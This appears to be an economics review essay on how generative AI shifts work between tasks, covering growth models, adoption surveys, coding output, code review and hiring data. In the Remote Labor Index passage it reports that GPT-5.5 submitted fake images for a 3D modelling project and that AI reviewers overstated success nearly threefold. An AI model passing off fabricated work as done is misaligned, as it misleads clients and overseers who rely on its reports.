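Firms have a strong reason to remove a bottleneck, because whatever is scarce becomes expensive. In Jones and Tonetti's model, however, a new idea improves machines equally at every task. Coey argues that in practice inventors would concentrate on the tasks that hold production back. Firms might also find ways to rely less on those tasks. Suppose unimproved tasks make up half of production, σ is 0.5 and labour can move. If firms redesigned their work so that these tasks made up only a quarter, the ceiling on output would rise from 4 to 16 times the starting level of output.

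Jones and Tonetti's model allows for new ways to do an existing task. Their example is preparing soil for planting, which farmers did by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. The model does not let firms eliminate a task. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would probably shift as different tasks became possible to automate, but their simulation leaves this out. Coey is therefore right that the model is incomplete, and adding what is missing would make growth faster. How much faster depends on whether the remaining tasks have not been automated because few people have tried or because they are hard to automate.

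Coey also suggests that AI could help people with the bottleneck tasks instead of replacing them. This would matter most if people always had to do some of the work. Growth in the model would then eventually fall to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. Coey further suggests including digital workers, whose number can grow quickly with investment. This alone may add little, because firms in the model can already invest in more machines, but it would make a large difference if digital workers could do tasks that no machine in the model can do.

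History gives some support to the slower view. Jones points out that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine and the internet. Jones also notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after early public trials. These examples show that useful inventions can take decades to change an economy, but none of them could do such a wide range of tasks.

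### If machines can do every task

Jones and Tonetti agree with their critics that the limit disappears if machines can do everything. Output then depends only on machines, which can produce more machines, and growth explodes. This takes about two centuries in their full-automation scenario, according to *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of their February 2026 talk. In the March version, if machines improve at the rate typical of private business since 1950, growth looks almost the same for the first 75 years whether or not they eventually do every task. If they improve as fast as in the computer industry, the paths separate before 2060.

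The gains come late because each remaining task matters more as others are automated. At σ = 0.5, with other inputs fixed, an unlimited supply of half of all tasks doubles output. An unlimited supply of 95 percent of tasks would multiply output by 20, and of 99 percent by 100. Jones therefore concludes that growth will accelerate strongly only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

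Bayesian Investor accepts this reasoning but expects automation to happen much sooner. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades include caring for a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires, and that robots will be able to do general physical work at around the same time. It therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

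The two sides disagree mainly about timing, which data on past automation cannot settle. According to the blog Future Economist, Jones told an audience in Berkeley that technologists had been right about AI's development in recent years but might overlook obstacles to its widespread use.

Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. This is true of the limit set by human labour, but other limits would remain. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to hold back growth after 2030. Suppose such inputs account for 10 percent of costs and their supply cannot grow. An unlimited supply of everything else would then raise output tenfold at σ = 0.5, but only 2.7 times at σ = 0.3. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would reach the first limit in about nine years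 and the second in less than four. Both limits would rise if AI helped expand the energy supply or reduce the need for scarce materials.

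## When generative AI should be expected to act as a task-biased change

How much AI speeds up growth depends largely on how many tasks it improves. It moves labour between tasks only if it improves some more than others and σ differs from 1, because otherwise the term (σ − 1) × (a_j − ā) in the elasticity condition is zero.

For a whole economy, the efficiency gain in a task, a_j, is an average over people who use AI for the task and people who do not. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, write a task's contribution to total productivity as

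share of all work × adoption rate × gain for those who use AI.

Suppose 40 percent of the people who draft use AI to do it, and it makes them 20 percent more productive. The average gain in drafting is then 8 percent. AI can be task-biased because its gains or its use differ between tasks, but these differences can also cancel out. If 20 percent of data analysts used AI and it made them 40 percent more productive at analysis, the average gain would again be 8 percent, and on average no labour would move between drafting and analysis.

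The elasticity condition also assumes that tasks are separate, so that faster drafting does not change how long the other tasks take. That may be wrong for a lawyer who learns a case by drafting the arguments. If AI drafts them, the lawyer may need longer to prepare for court.

| Condition for task bias | Test | What a neutral technology would show |
|---|---|---|
| Gains differ between tasks | Time the same people on several tasks, with and without AI | The same percentage gain in every task |
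| Use differs between tasks | Ask people which of their tasks they use AI for | The same adoption rate for every task |
| The affected tasks are separate from the rest | Speed up one task and time the others | Every task speeds up by the same percentage |
| σ differs from 1 | Give a random half of the staff AI for one task and compare how they divide their week | No change in how they divide it |

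The last test also gives a value for σ. In the office where drafting became 20 percent more efficient, drafting time fell from ten hours a week to about nine hours and twenty minutes. Relative to the time spent on other tasks, this is a fall of about 9 log points, for an efficiency gain of about 18 log points. Dividing the change in relative time by the efficiency gain gives −0.5, which equals σ − 1, so σ is 0.5. A short trial could give too low a value, because the firm might need months to find a use for extra pages. Althoff and Reichardt's figure of 0.49 for tasks within an occupation suggests that σ is usually below 1 inside jobs.

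There is less evidence on how much the gains differ within a job. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports productivity gains of about 20 to 60 percent in controlled experiments and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. But more than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. The experiments show that AI can speed up many separate tasks, but not how the gain varies across everything one person does in a week.

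### Why people with the same job may use AI differently

Using AI takes time, because somebody has to write the instructions and check the results. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models how workers decide whether to use AI, given the time it takes. In the model, an AI tool produces tasks in a fixed mix, such as three drafts for every analysis. The paper calls this mix the tool's direction and measures the tool's capability by its output per hour of supervision. Workers use the tool if it raises their total output.

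The value of an extra draft depends on the worker. Koren and colleagues define a task's shadow price as the output a worker would gain from being able to do slightly more of it. The shadow price is high when the job needs a lot of the task and the worker finds it hard, so a high price identifies the worker's bottleneck. A worker adopts the tool if, at these prices, an hour of supervising it produces more value than an hour of working alone.

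Suppose two consultants have the same job, and each produces work worth $110 an hour. The first is slow at analysis, so an extra analysis is worth $60 and an extra draft only $20. The second is slow at drafting, so the values are reversed. With an hour of a consultant's supervision, a tool produces two analyses and one draft. This output is worth $140 to the first consultant, who adopts the tool, and $100 to the second, who does not.

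With a constant elasticity, the shadow price of a task is proportional to

(θ / s)^(1/(γ + σ)),

where θ is the task's weight in the job, s is the worker's skill at it, and γ is how easily the worker can shift effort between tasks. If σ is 0.5 and γ is 1.5, a worker with a quarter of a colleague's skill at one task, and the same skill at everything else, has twice the colleague's relative shadow price for it. The hours people spend on a task are a poor guide to this price. They may spend a long time on a task because the job requires it or because they are good at it, and AI helps most where a task is both necessary and difficult for them.

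Workers may also use a tool for only part of the week. Suppose an employee can complete one draft or one analysis an hour, the job gives both equal weight, and σ is 0.5. The tool produces three drafts for every analysis. In the model, the employee starts using the tool when an hour of supervision yields more than one item in total, and stops working by hand when it yields three. At two items an hour, the employee spends about 73 percent of the time supervising the tool and the rest doing analyses by hand, since the tool produces fewer of those. Output is about 61 percent higher than without the tool.

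Adoption can spread quickly once a tool passes the minimum capability needed to be useful. Koren and colleagues draw the tool's mix of tasks and the worker's shadow prices as two arrows and measure the angle between them. At zero degrees, the tool's mix matches the worker's needs exactly, and at 90 degrees it produces only tasks that have no extra value to the worker. A tool 1 percent above the minimum capability is worth using at angles up to about 8 degrees. The limit rises to about 25 degrees at 10 percent above the minimum and to 60 degrees at twice the minimum. A second tool has to meet a higher standard because the first has already made the worker more productive.

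The paper is theoretical and does not test these predictions. A fixed mix of tasks also describes a specialised tool better than a chatbot, which can switch between writing drafts and analysing data. But the model gives a good reason to expect different patterns of use among people whose jobs look identical, and survey data now show such differences.

### Wide but shallow use

Bick and colleagues used the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 with about 5,000 respondents in each round. Nobody can answer questions about thousands of tasks, so the researchers asked for each worker's occupation and then showed the worker the ten most important activities O*NET lists for it. The worker marked which of these they did and which of those generative AI regularly helped with. A task's adoption rate is the share of people doing it who use AI for it. The task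 data come from four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026.

In May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Adoption was highest for reading documents to gather technical information (61 percent), preparing research reports (61 percent) and designing integrated computer systems (60 percent). No respondent reported using it for driving trucks, collecting biological specimens from patients or preparing treatment areas. Some of these zeros may be based on as few as 20 workers, so the true rates could be several percent, but the gap between these tasks and research and analysis is far too large to be sampling error.

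Bick and colleagues call AI adoption "widespread but shallow". About four in ten tasks had adoption rates above 20 percent, but fewer than 3 percent had rates above 50 percent, and none reached 70 percent. Some occupations had higher rates than any single task. For example, 79 percent of software developers used AI for at least part of their work, but not all for the same tasks.

The task explains only about 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13 percent, while accounting for each person's general tendency to use AI raises it to 44 percent. Much of the variation is therefore between people who do the same work. If one accountant uses AI for everything and a colleague never uses it, the first gains an advantage over the second, but neither has a new reason to shift time between tasks.

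AI use may become more even across tasks as people gain experience. Bick and colleagues estimate that when AI use in a worker's other tasks rises by 10 percentage points, the chance that the worker uses it for a given task rises by 5 to 7 points. To reduce bias from enthusiasts who use AI for everything, they predicted each person's use from how often other people used AI for the same tasks. The estimate could still be biased if enthusiasts choose jobs with many suitable tasks, because the researchers could control only for broad occupations. Tasks vary too little within detailed ones. If the estimate is right, people who learn to use AI for one task will extend it to others, and differences in AI use between their tasks will narrow.

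The survey also misses AI that people use without noticing, such as automatic writing suggestions, and it records whether people do a task but not how many hours they spend on it.

### Exposure scores and chat logs

Before researchers had such data, they mostly relied on exposure scores, which predict where AI could be useful. In the best-known set, by Eloundou and colleagues, a task counts as exposed if a language model could at least double productivity in it. Its scores assume different levels of AI capability.

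Bick and colleagues compared these scores with actual use. The score that assumes the greatest capability explains about half of the differences in adoption between occupations and 44 percent of those between tasks, compared with 5 percent and 7 percent for the score that assumes the least. Even the better score explains less than 3 percent of the variation in whether a particular worker uses AI for a particular task. This would be expected if adoption depends on each worker's own bottlenecks, but employers' rules and workers' experience could produce the same result.

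Some of the largest errors were for receptionists and medical secretaries. Based on their exposure, 54 and 61 percent were predicted to use AI, but only 8 and 17 percent did. Bick and colleagues suggest that such workers may have weaker technical skills, handle confidential data or have to follow set procedures. Chief executives and information security analysts, who have more freedom to decide how they work, used AI more than predicted.

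Exposure scores are also limited as a test of task bias because they record only whether AI's productivity gain in a task passes a threshold, while the movement of labour depends on the size of the gain. With a threshold of 100 percent, tasks with gains of 10 percent and 90 percent both count as unexposed, and tasks with gains of 110 percent and 500 percent both count as exposed. Scores also go out of date. Bick and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which newer models produced notably different scores using the same method. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that exposure measures feasibility and leaves out the economic, legal and social factors that determine adoption.

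AI companies can observe use by sorting conversations into tasks. But a task's share of conversations depends on how common the task is, how many conversations it takes, and its adoption rate. If one task is twice as common as another and needs three times as many conversations, it will appear six times as often in the logs even if both have the same adoption rate.

Conversations also rarely include the user's occupation. When an economics professor asks for help with data, the correct O*NET task is researching a topic in the professor's field, but software that classifies the task from the conversation alone may label it as data analysis. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data are classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. The ten most common tasks account for 46 to 61 percent of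 use in the logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but only 22 percent in the survey.

The logs therefore overstate how concentrated AI use is in a few occupational tasks. They may still correctly show that people use AI mainly for a few basic activities, such as editing. Most people who edit do so while preparing a report or a legal document, so a large gain in editing produces a small gain in each of many O*NET tasks.

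### If AI makes thinking cheaper in general

Many office tasks rely on the same basic activities, which gives some support to the view that AI improves cognitive work in general. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI is pushing the cost of cognitive work towards zero wherever people can measure the result, regardless of the work's complexity or the training it used to require. If they are right, the distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks would no longer show which jobs machines can do.

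A gain of this kind would be nearly uniform across office tasks. The bias would favor cognitive work over work that is physical or depends on human contact. But Catalini and colleagues make an exception for checking what AI has produced. They expect the cost of checking to fall much more slowly because it takes human time, which would make it a weak link. They call the result "measurability-biased" technical change, so their theory still involves task bias, but the bias depends on how measurable a task is.

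The range of work AI can do has widened quickly. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, organise calendars, analyse scientific data and build websites. In a simulation of computer tasks, it scored 73 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 66 percent and took about 75 minutes.

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, with 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026 the record was 16.1 percent, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude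 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for the new Fable model.

This is strong evidence that AI is spreading across office work, but an overall success rate does not show whether the successes are distributed evenly across the 23 fields. The index also supports the exception for checking. 新智元 reports that when the index's developers tried using AI reviewers in place of people, the AI reviewers overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

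Other tests show that AI capability is still uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of the employee standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two score similarly on Epoch's general index. The earlier GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Because Epoch's tasks come from a single research organisation, they are better evidence that gaps remain than of their size in a typical office.

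Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, concludes that AI is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but still much worse at important parts of many of them. This comparison excludes physical work and dealing with other people, and Mollick notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

Even if AI were equally capable at every task, it might not be used equally for all of them. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026) argue that many tasks are not valuable enough to justify paying for the best models, and they expect AI's impact to become less even across the economy. Their argument applies mainly to the most expensive models, since a cheaper one may be good enough for a simple task.

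The evidence on capability is also more recent than the evidence on use. Bick and colleagues' latest data are from May 2026, before the Remote Labor Index rose from 16 to 41 percent. The data show that people used AI unevenly across tasks in the year to that month, but they cannot show how people will use the newer models.

### What happens as AI covers more tasks

Suppose an office job splits the week equally among drafting, analysis, planning and client calls, and σ is 0.5. At first, AI roughly doubles efficiency in drafting and analysis, a log gain of 0.7, and does nothing for planning or client calls. Later models raise the log gain in drafting and analysis to 0.9, or about two and a half times the original efficiency, and also double efficiency in planning and client calls.

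| | AI improves two tasks | AI improves all four |
|---|---|---|
| Log gains in drafting and analysis | 0.7 each | 0.9 each |
| Log gains in planning and calls | 0 | 0.7 each |
| Average log gain | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Change in time share, drafting and analysis | −17.5% | −5% |
| Change in time share, planning and calls | +17.5% | +5% |
| Rise in output | 38% | 122% |

All changes are relative to the original week. In the first case, the average gain is 0.35, and the gains in drafting and analysis are 0.35 above it. Multiplying this difference by σ − 1 gives a 17.5 percent fall in the time each takes, from 25 percent of the week to just under 21 percent. In the second case, their gains are only 0.1 above the average, and each takes nearly 24 percent of the week. Output rises by almost as much as it would if every task had a log gain of 0.8.

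Time therefore moves back towards drafting and analysis in the later period, although AI has improved both tasks further. A study that began after the first improvement could find people spending more time on the tasks that AI does best, because the other tasks had started to catch up.

The table assumes that people still do all four tasks with AI's help. If AI takes over drafting and analysis completely, the employee can spend the whole week on planning and calls. If it takes over all four, the job has no tasks left, and the employee has to look for different work. As AI covers more tasks, its effect therefore gets closer to a general productivity gain if people keep doing those tasks, and closer to general displacement if they do not. The Remote Labor Index measures projects that AI completes from start to finish, so its rise suggests a shift towards displacement, at least in freelance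 work. Epoch's results suggest that many other tasks still need a person.

Even if people keep all their office tasks, the bias between office work and other work could grow. Suppose office work and other work each employ half of all workers, office work has an average log productivity gain of 0.8, and other work does not improve. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5 and workers can move freely, office work's share of employment falls from 50 to about 40 percent. If the elasticity is 1.57, the value Althoff and Reichardt use between occupations, the share rises to about 61 percent. In both cases, office workers would divide their week almost as they did before AI.

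## How people's time and output shifted where AI sped up some tasks

AI can change how long people spend on a task, how much they produce and how valuable the result is, and these can move in different directions. A programmer might spend fewer hours writing code and write more of it, without making software that more people want to use. Most studies of what happened after people adopted AI measure only time or only output.

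### Faster chores and more leisure at home

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* measures time. It uses browsing records from American home computers and sorts websites into productive ones (such as search engines, shops and school sites), leisure ones and mixed ones. In its model, ChatGPT makes people more efficient at productive browsing and does nothing for leisure browsing. The change in the time a household spends on an activity, in logs, is

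(η − 1) × efficiency gain − η × change in the value of an hour.

Each activity has its own elasticity, η, which works much as σ does between tasks. The value of an hour is what the household would gain from one more hour online. When chores become quicker, hours are less scarce and their value falls, so the household has more time for both activities. The first term applies only to productive browsing, and it reduces the time spent there if η is below 1, as in the elasticity condition.

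Leisure browsing therefore shows the general effect on its own, and comparing the two activities removes it. The comparison has to allow for the fact that people with more time online spend it disproportionately on leisure. The researchers measured this using rainfall, which keeps people indoors. When rain raised total browsing by 1 percent, productive browsing rose by 0.93 percent and leisure browsing by 1.37 percent. Without any efficiency gain, productive browsing should thus rise by about 0.68 percent for each 1 percent rise in leisure browsing. The estimating equation treats any shortfall as a sign of greater efficiency:

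scaled efficiency gain = 0.68 × change in leisure time − change in productive time.

"Scaled" means that the gain is multiplied by 1 − η for productive browsing.

People often start using ChatGPT when their lives change, such as after losing a job, and such changes would alter their browsing anyway. The researchers therefore predicted adoption from households' browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A household counted as more exposed if it spent more of its time on sites where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five main activities. They then compared browsing in 2022 and 2024 for about 43,000 households of similar age, income and region.

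Households with one standard deviation more exposure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT by 2024. Their leisure browsing grew about 4 percent more than other households' did, but their productive browsing grew no more. Before ChatGPT's release, the two groups' browsing had followed similar trends. If the extra adopters account for the whole difference, adopting ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5 and raised productive browsing by 1 percent. Both estimates are very imprecise, with 95 percent ranges of about 1.1 to 18 times the original level for leisure browsing and about a third to nearly three times for productive browsing.

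Putting the central estimates into the equation gives 0.68 × 151 − 1, or about 101 log points, which is a scaled gain of 175 percent. If ChatGPT also made leisure browsing somewhat more efficient, the figure could be as low as 76 percent. The study describes this range as roughly a doubling of efficiency, but both figures are scaled. At its preferred elasticity, 1 − η is only about 0.16, and removing the scaling gives a gain of between 32 times and about 500 times. A gain of that size is not believable as an average for everything people do on productive sites, even if ChatGPT might turn half an hour of searching into two minutes.

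Total browsing rose to about 3.5 times its original level, and productive browsing did not fall, so the extra hours of leisure browsing must have replaced activities that were not recorded, perhaps phone use or television. If adopters merely switched from watching videos on a phone to watching them on a computer, the change would have appeared in the equation as an efficiency gain. Households that used ChatGPT only on a phone also count as non-adopters, which could exaggerate the effect per adopter.

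There is better evidence that people used ChatGPT for chores. In the half-hours when they used it, 80 percent of their browsing was on productive sites, 25 percentage points more than for similar households that never used it. Adopting ChatGPT also reduced the share of browsing that went to search sites. ChatGPT probably saved people time on some chores, but the study cannot show how much, or whether they did the chores better.

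### From lines of code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measure the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A developer saves a set of changes as a commit, then proposes adding them to the project in a pull request, which other developers can review. From time to time, the team packages the project as a release for users.

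The study covers three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone and return a finished pull request. Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a developer who was active on the same date a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have used AI undetected. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

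| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All three tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | about +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | about +30% |

The last column adds up effects that Demirer and colleagues estimated separately, partly for different developers. The increases shrink at almost every step towards a release. In their model, each stage combines the work arriving from the previous stage with human effort, and the elasticity between the two determines how much of a gain gets through. If the arriving work grows by a factor of A and human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

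[0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25, and 0.75 is the weight of the arriving work. Demirer and colleagues chose both values to fit the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. By the formula, this gives 1.54 times as many files, 1.30 times as many commits and, three stages later, 1.09 times as many releases. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9.5 percent. Supervised agents raised releases by more than this because they also helped with later stages.

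An elasticity of 0.25 is even lower than the 0.49 that Althoff and Reichardt use for tasks within an occupation. It is correct only if developers put no more effort into the later stages than before. If they spent some of the time they saved on reviewing and testing, the true elasticity is lower still. But if AI tools write wordier code, the number of lines exaggerates the initial gain and makes the elasticity look too low.

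The number of releases may also have grown slowly for reasons unrelated to bottlenecks. A release has no fixed size, so a team that publishes one every month could double its new features without publishing more often. The release figures cover only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI. These developers may be more active than average, and more active developers gained less. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers but by 62 percent among the most active. Demirer and colleagues find that gains shrink towards the release stage among developers at different levels of activity, so differences in activity can explain only part of the pattern.

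MIT Sloan's article on the study concludes that AI raises productivity most when it eases constraints later in a process. Demirer suggests finding where people spend too much time and using AI there.

### How one company dealt with the queue for review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these constraints at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer produced 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

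He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer adopted AI. To account for other changes at the firm, they used developers there whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group. They attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at the same time, so they cannot tell whether AI caused it. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

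The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The gain therefore seems to reflect at least more code, not just the same code divided differently. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The firm's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half.

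| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, the number of pull requests with a reviewer's written comments still rose by about two-thirds. More code led to more human review, as one would expect if writing and reviewing are complements. But review grew much less than code did, because the firm let software check more of the work and people approved more of it without comment. Review still caused delays. Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same author.

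How much review limits output therefore depends partly on how much review a firm requires. This firm loosened that constraint, and the effect on quality is unclear. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. However, many faults do not lead to reversals, including code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The number of pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than the number that added features, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. Neither they nor Demirer and colleagues measured testing directly.

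The study measures output in pull requests, an intermediate product that can be worth a lot or nothing to customers. It also shows that the extra output cost money. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the firm's main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

### More apps without more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores to see whether the additional software reached users. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026. In Google's Play store, a long decline in new apps partly reversed.

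Total use of new apps did not rise in any of the three stores. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025.

Ratings and downloads measure value better than a count of commits does, but still only roughly. A person who switches to an app that suits them better gains something even if total downloads stay the same. Demirer and colleagues go too far when they rule this out on the grounds that a growing share of new apps found almost no users. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise by a third.

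Either weak demand or poor quality could explain the flat totals. People have limited time for apps, and search rankings can show only a few, so twice as many good apps might still share the same number of downloads. In that case, faster review and testing would not help. Demirer and colleagues cannot separate these explanations and note that a year may be too short for users to find new apps.

AI may also have changed which apps people make. Few people will spend a month writing an app that only they and a few friends would use, but many more will if it takes a day. Such apps can be worth making and still add almost nothing to total output.

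### Why saved time may not go into better work

Developers might also stop improving an app sooner because AI has made it easier to start the next one. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) analyse this choice for scientists in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*. Their mathematical model uses no data and assumes that AI saves time without causing errors.

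In the model, a researcher spends some time on a project before learning how valuable it could be, and then either drops it or develops it. Development starts with required work, such as making figures and formatting the paper. After that, the researcher can keep refining the paper, with diminishing returns. The best time to stop is when another week of refinement would add less value than the researcher produces in an average week across all projects.

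Suppose each paper could be worth up to 100 points, and a week of refinement captures about 39 percent of the remaining value. Discovery and required work together take 4.8 weeks per paper. The researcher does best by refining each paper for 3.2 weeks, which brings it to 80 points, and earns 10 points a week on average. If AI cuts the 4.8 weeks to 2.3, the researcher does best by stopping refinement after 2.4 weeks, at 70 points, and earns 15 points a week. The researcher stops sooner because an hour spent on the next paper now achieves more than it did before.

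If AI instead doubles the speed of refinement, the researcher brings each paper to 87 points in 2.1 weeks. Researchers can therefore sometimes spend less time on refinement without producing a less refined paper.

When projects differ in value, AI also changes which ones researchers finish. If AI speeds up discovery, researchers become more selective because they can drop a weak project and find a better one sooner. If it speeds up the work required to finish a project, they become less selective because even a weak result now takes little time to write up. Duede and colleagues expect researchers to become less selective in fields where collecting data takes most of the time and AI helps mainly with analysis and writing. The number of papers could then rise while their average value falls.

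The researcher's total value per week rises in all of these cases, so a researcher can be more productive even if the papers are less polished. But the model includes only the researcher's own time. Each additional paper also needs reviewers, and Duede and colleagues point out that rising submissions are already straining peer review, much as pull requests strained review at the software firm.

### Who does what in a research team

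AI may also change how colleagues divide up a project. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied 117,211 papers published in *PLOS ONE* between 2018 and 2025. The papers state which authors contributed to each of 14 roles, such as analysing data, writing software or drafting the text. These statements record who took part in a task, but not how long it took or how good the result was.

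After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the number of authors working on each task fell below its earlier trend, especially for developing ideas, carrying out the research and writing. Authors also took on fewer kinds of task and overlapped less with one another, even though AI helps people with work outside their specialty. Bianchini and Coroama's explanation is that AI replaces some of the help that colleagues used to give one another within a task. For example, a researcher who once needed two co-authors to draft a paper can now do it alone, which leaves the co-authors free to focus on their own parts.

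The narrower range of tasks and the smaller overlap between authors partly measure the same change. Suppose a team of four divides ten roles, with an average of 2.4 people in each role, so each person has six roles on average. If the average falls to two people per role, each person has five. The narrower range of tasks is therefore not separate evidence of specialisation, although the smaller overlap could be.

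The changes occurred mainly in teams whose members had never worked together. Teams whose members had all worked together before changed much less, perhaps because they already had a settled way of dividing the work. This fits the view that AI made a new division of labour possible but habit slowed teams in adopting it. However, the study compares papers with an earlier trend and has no data on which teams used AI. Other changes after 2022, such as the end of pandemic restrictions on laboratories and fieldwork, could also have affected new teams more than established ones.

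## How hiring, freelance work and employment shifted

When AI changes what people do at work, employers may also change whom they hire. Researchers can track such changes through job advertisements, company payments and payroll records, but they cannot observe the same labour market without AI. They therefore usually compare jobs more exposed to AI with jobs less exposed to it, or people and firms that use AI with those that do not.

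This kind of comparison shows only relative changes. Any effect that AI has on all jobs alike drops out, as the average gain ā does in the elasticity condition. Economists call this lost common effect the "missing intercept". The table shows two imaginary economies, each starting with 100,000 jobs exposed to AI and 100,000 not exposed.

| | First economy | Second economy |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs at the end | 108,000 | 81,000 |
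| Other jobs at the end | 120,000 | 90,000 |
| Exposed jobs, relative to keeping pace with the others | −10% | −10% |
| Change in total employment | +14% | −14.5% |

A researcher who sees only the 10 percent gap cannot tell which economy it came from. Data on total employment would help, but total employment also depends on interest rates, population growth and other changes over the period.

A gap can also appear when workers move from exposed jobs to other jobs. If each group starts with 100,000 workers and 5,000 make that move, the groups end up with 95,000 and 105,000. Employment in exposed jobs is then about 9.5 percent lower than in other jobs, although total employment has not changed.

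### What employers ask for in job advertisements

Employers can respond to AI by advertising different jobs or by changing the tasks in the jobs they advertise. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, separate the two using a sample of 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. A language model listed the tasks in each advertisement and judged whether generative AI could substantially reduce the time each task takes. The researchers then grouped the advertisements by occupation, industry and seniority, and divided the change in average exposure into three parts:

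Σ Δw × e + Σ w × Δe + Σ Δw × Δe.

Here w is a group's initial share of advertisements, e is its initial exposure, and Δ means the change in each. The first part comes from changes in the mix of jobs, the second from changes in the tasks within those jobs, and the third from both changing together.

Suppose half of all advertisements are for copywriters, with an exposure of 60 percent, and half are for event organisers, with an exposure of 20 percent. Later, only 40 percent of advertisements are for copywriters, and employers have rewritten the organisers' job so that its exposure is 10 percent. Average exposure falls from 40 to 30 percent. The changed mix accounts for four of the ten percentage points, the rewritten job for five, and the interaction between the two for one.

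From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, changes in the mix of jobs advertised accounted for 52 percent of the observed fall in average exposure, changes within jobs for 39.5 percent and the interaction between the two for 8.5 percent. The 39.5 percent is evidence of a shift between tasks, since it comes from comparing advertisements for the same kind of job. AI could have caused that shift by taking over the exposed tasks, or by making workers faster at them if tasks are complements. But these figures do not show whether total demand for labour fell, because average exposure would have stayed the same if employers had posted half as many advertisements of every kind.

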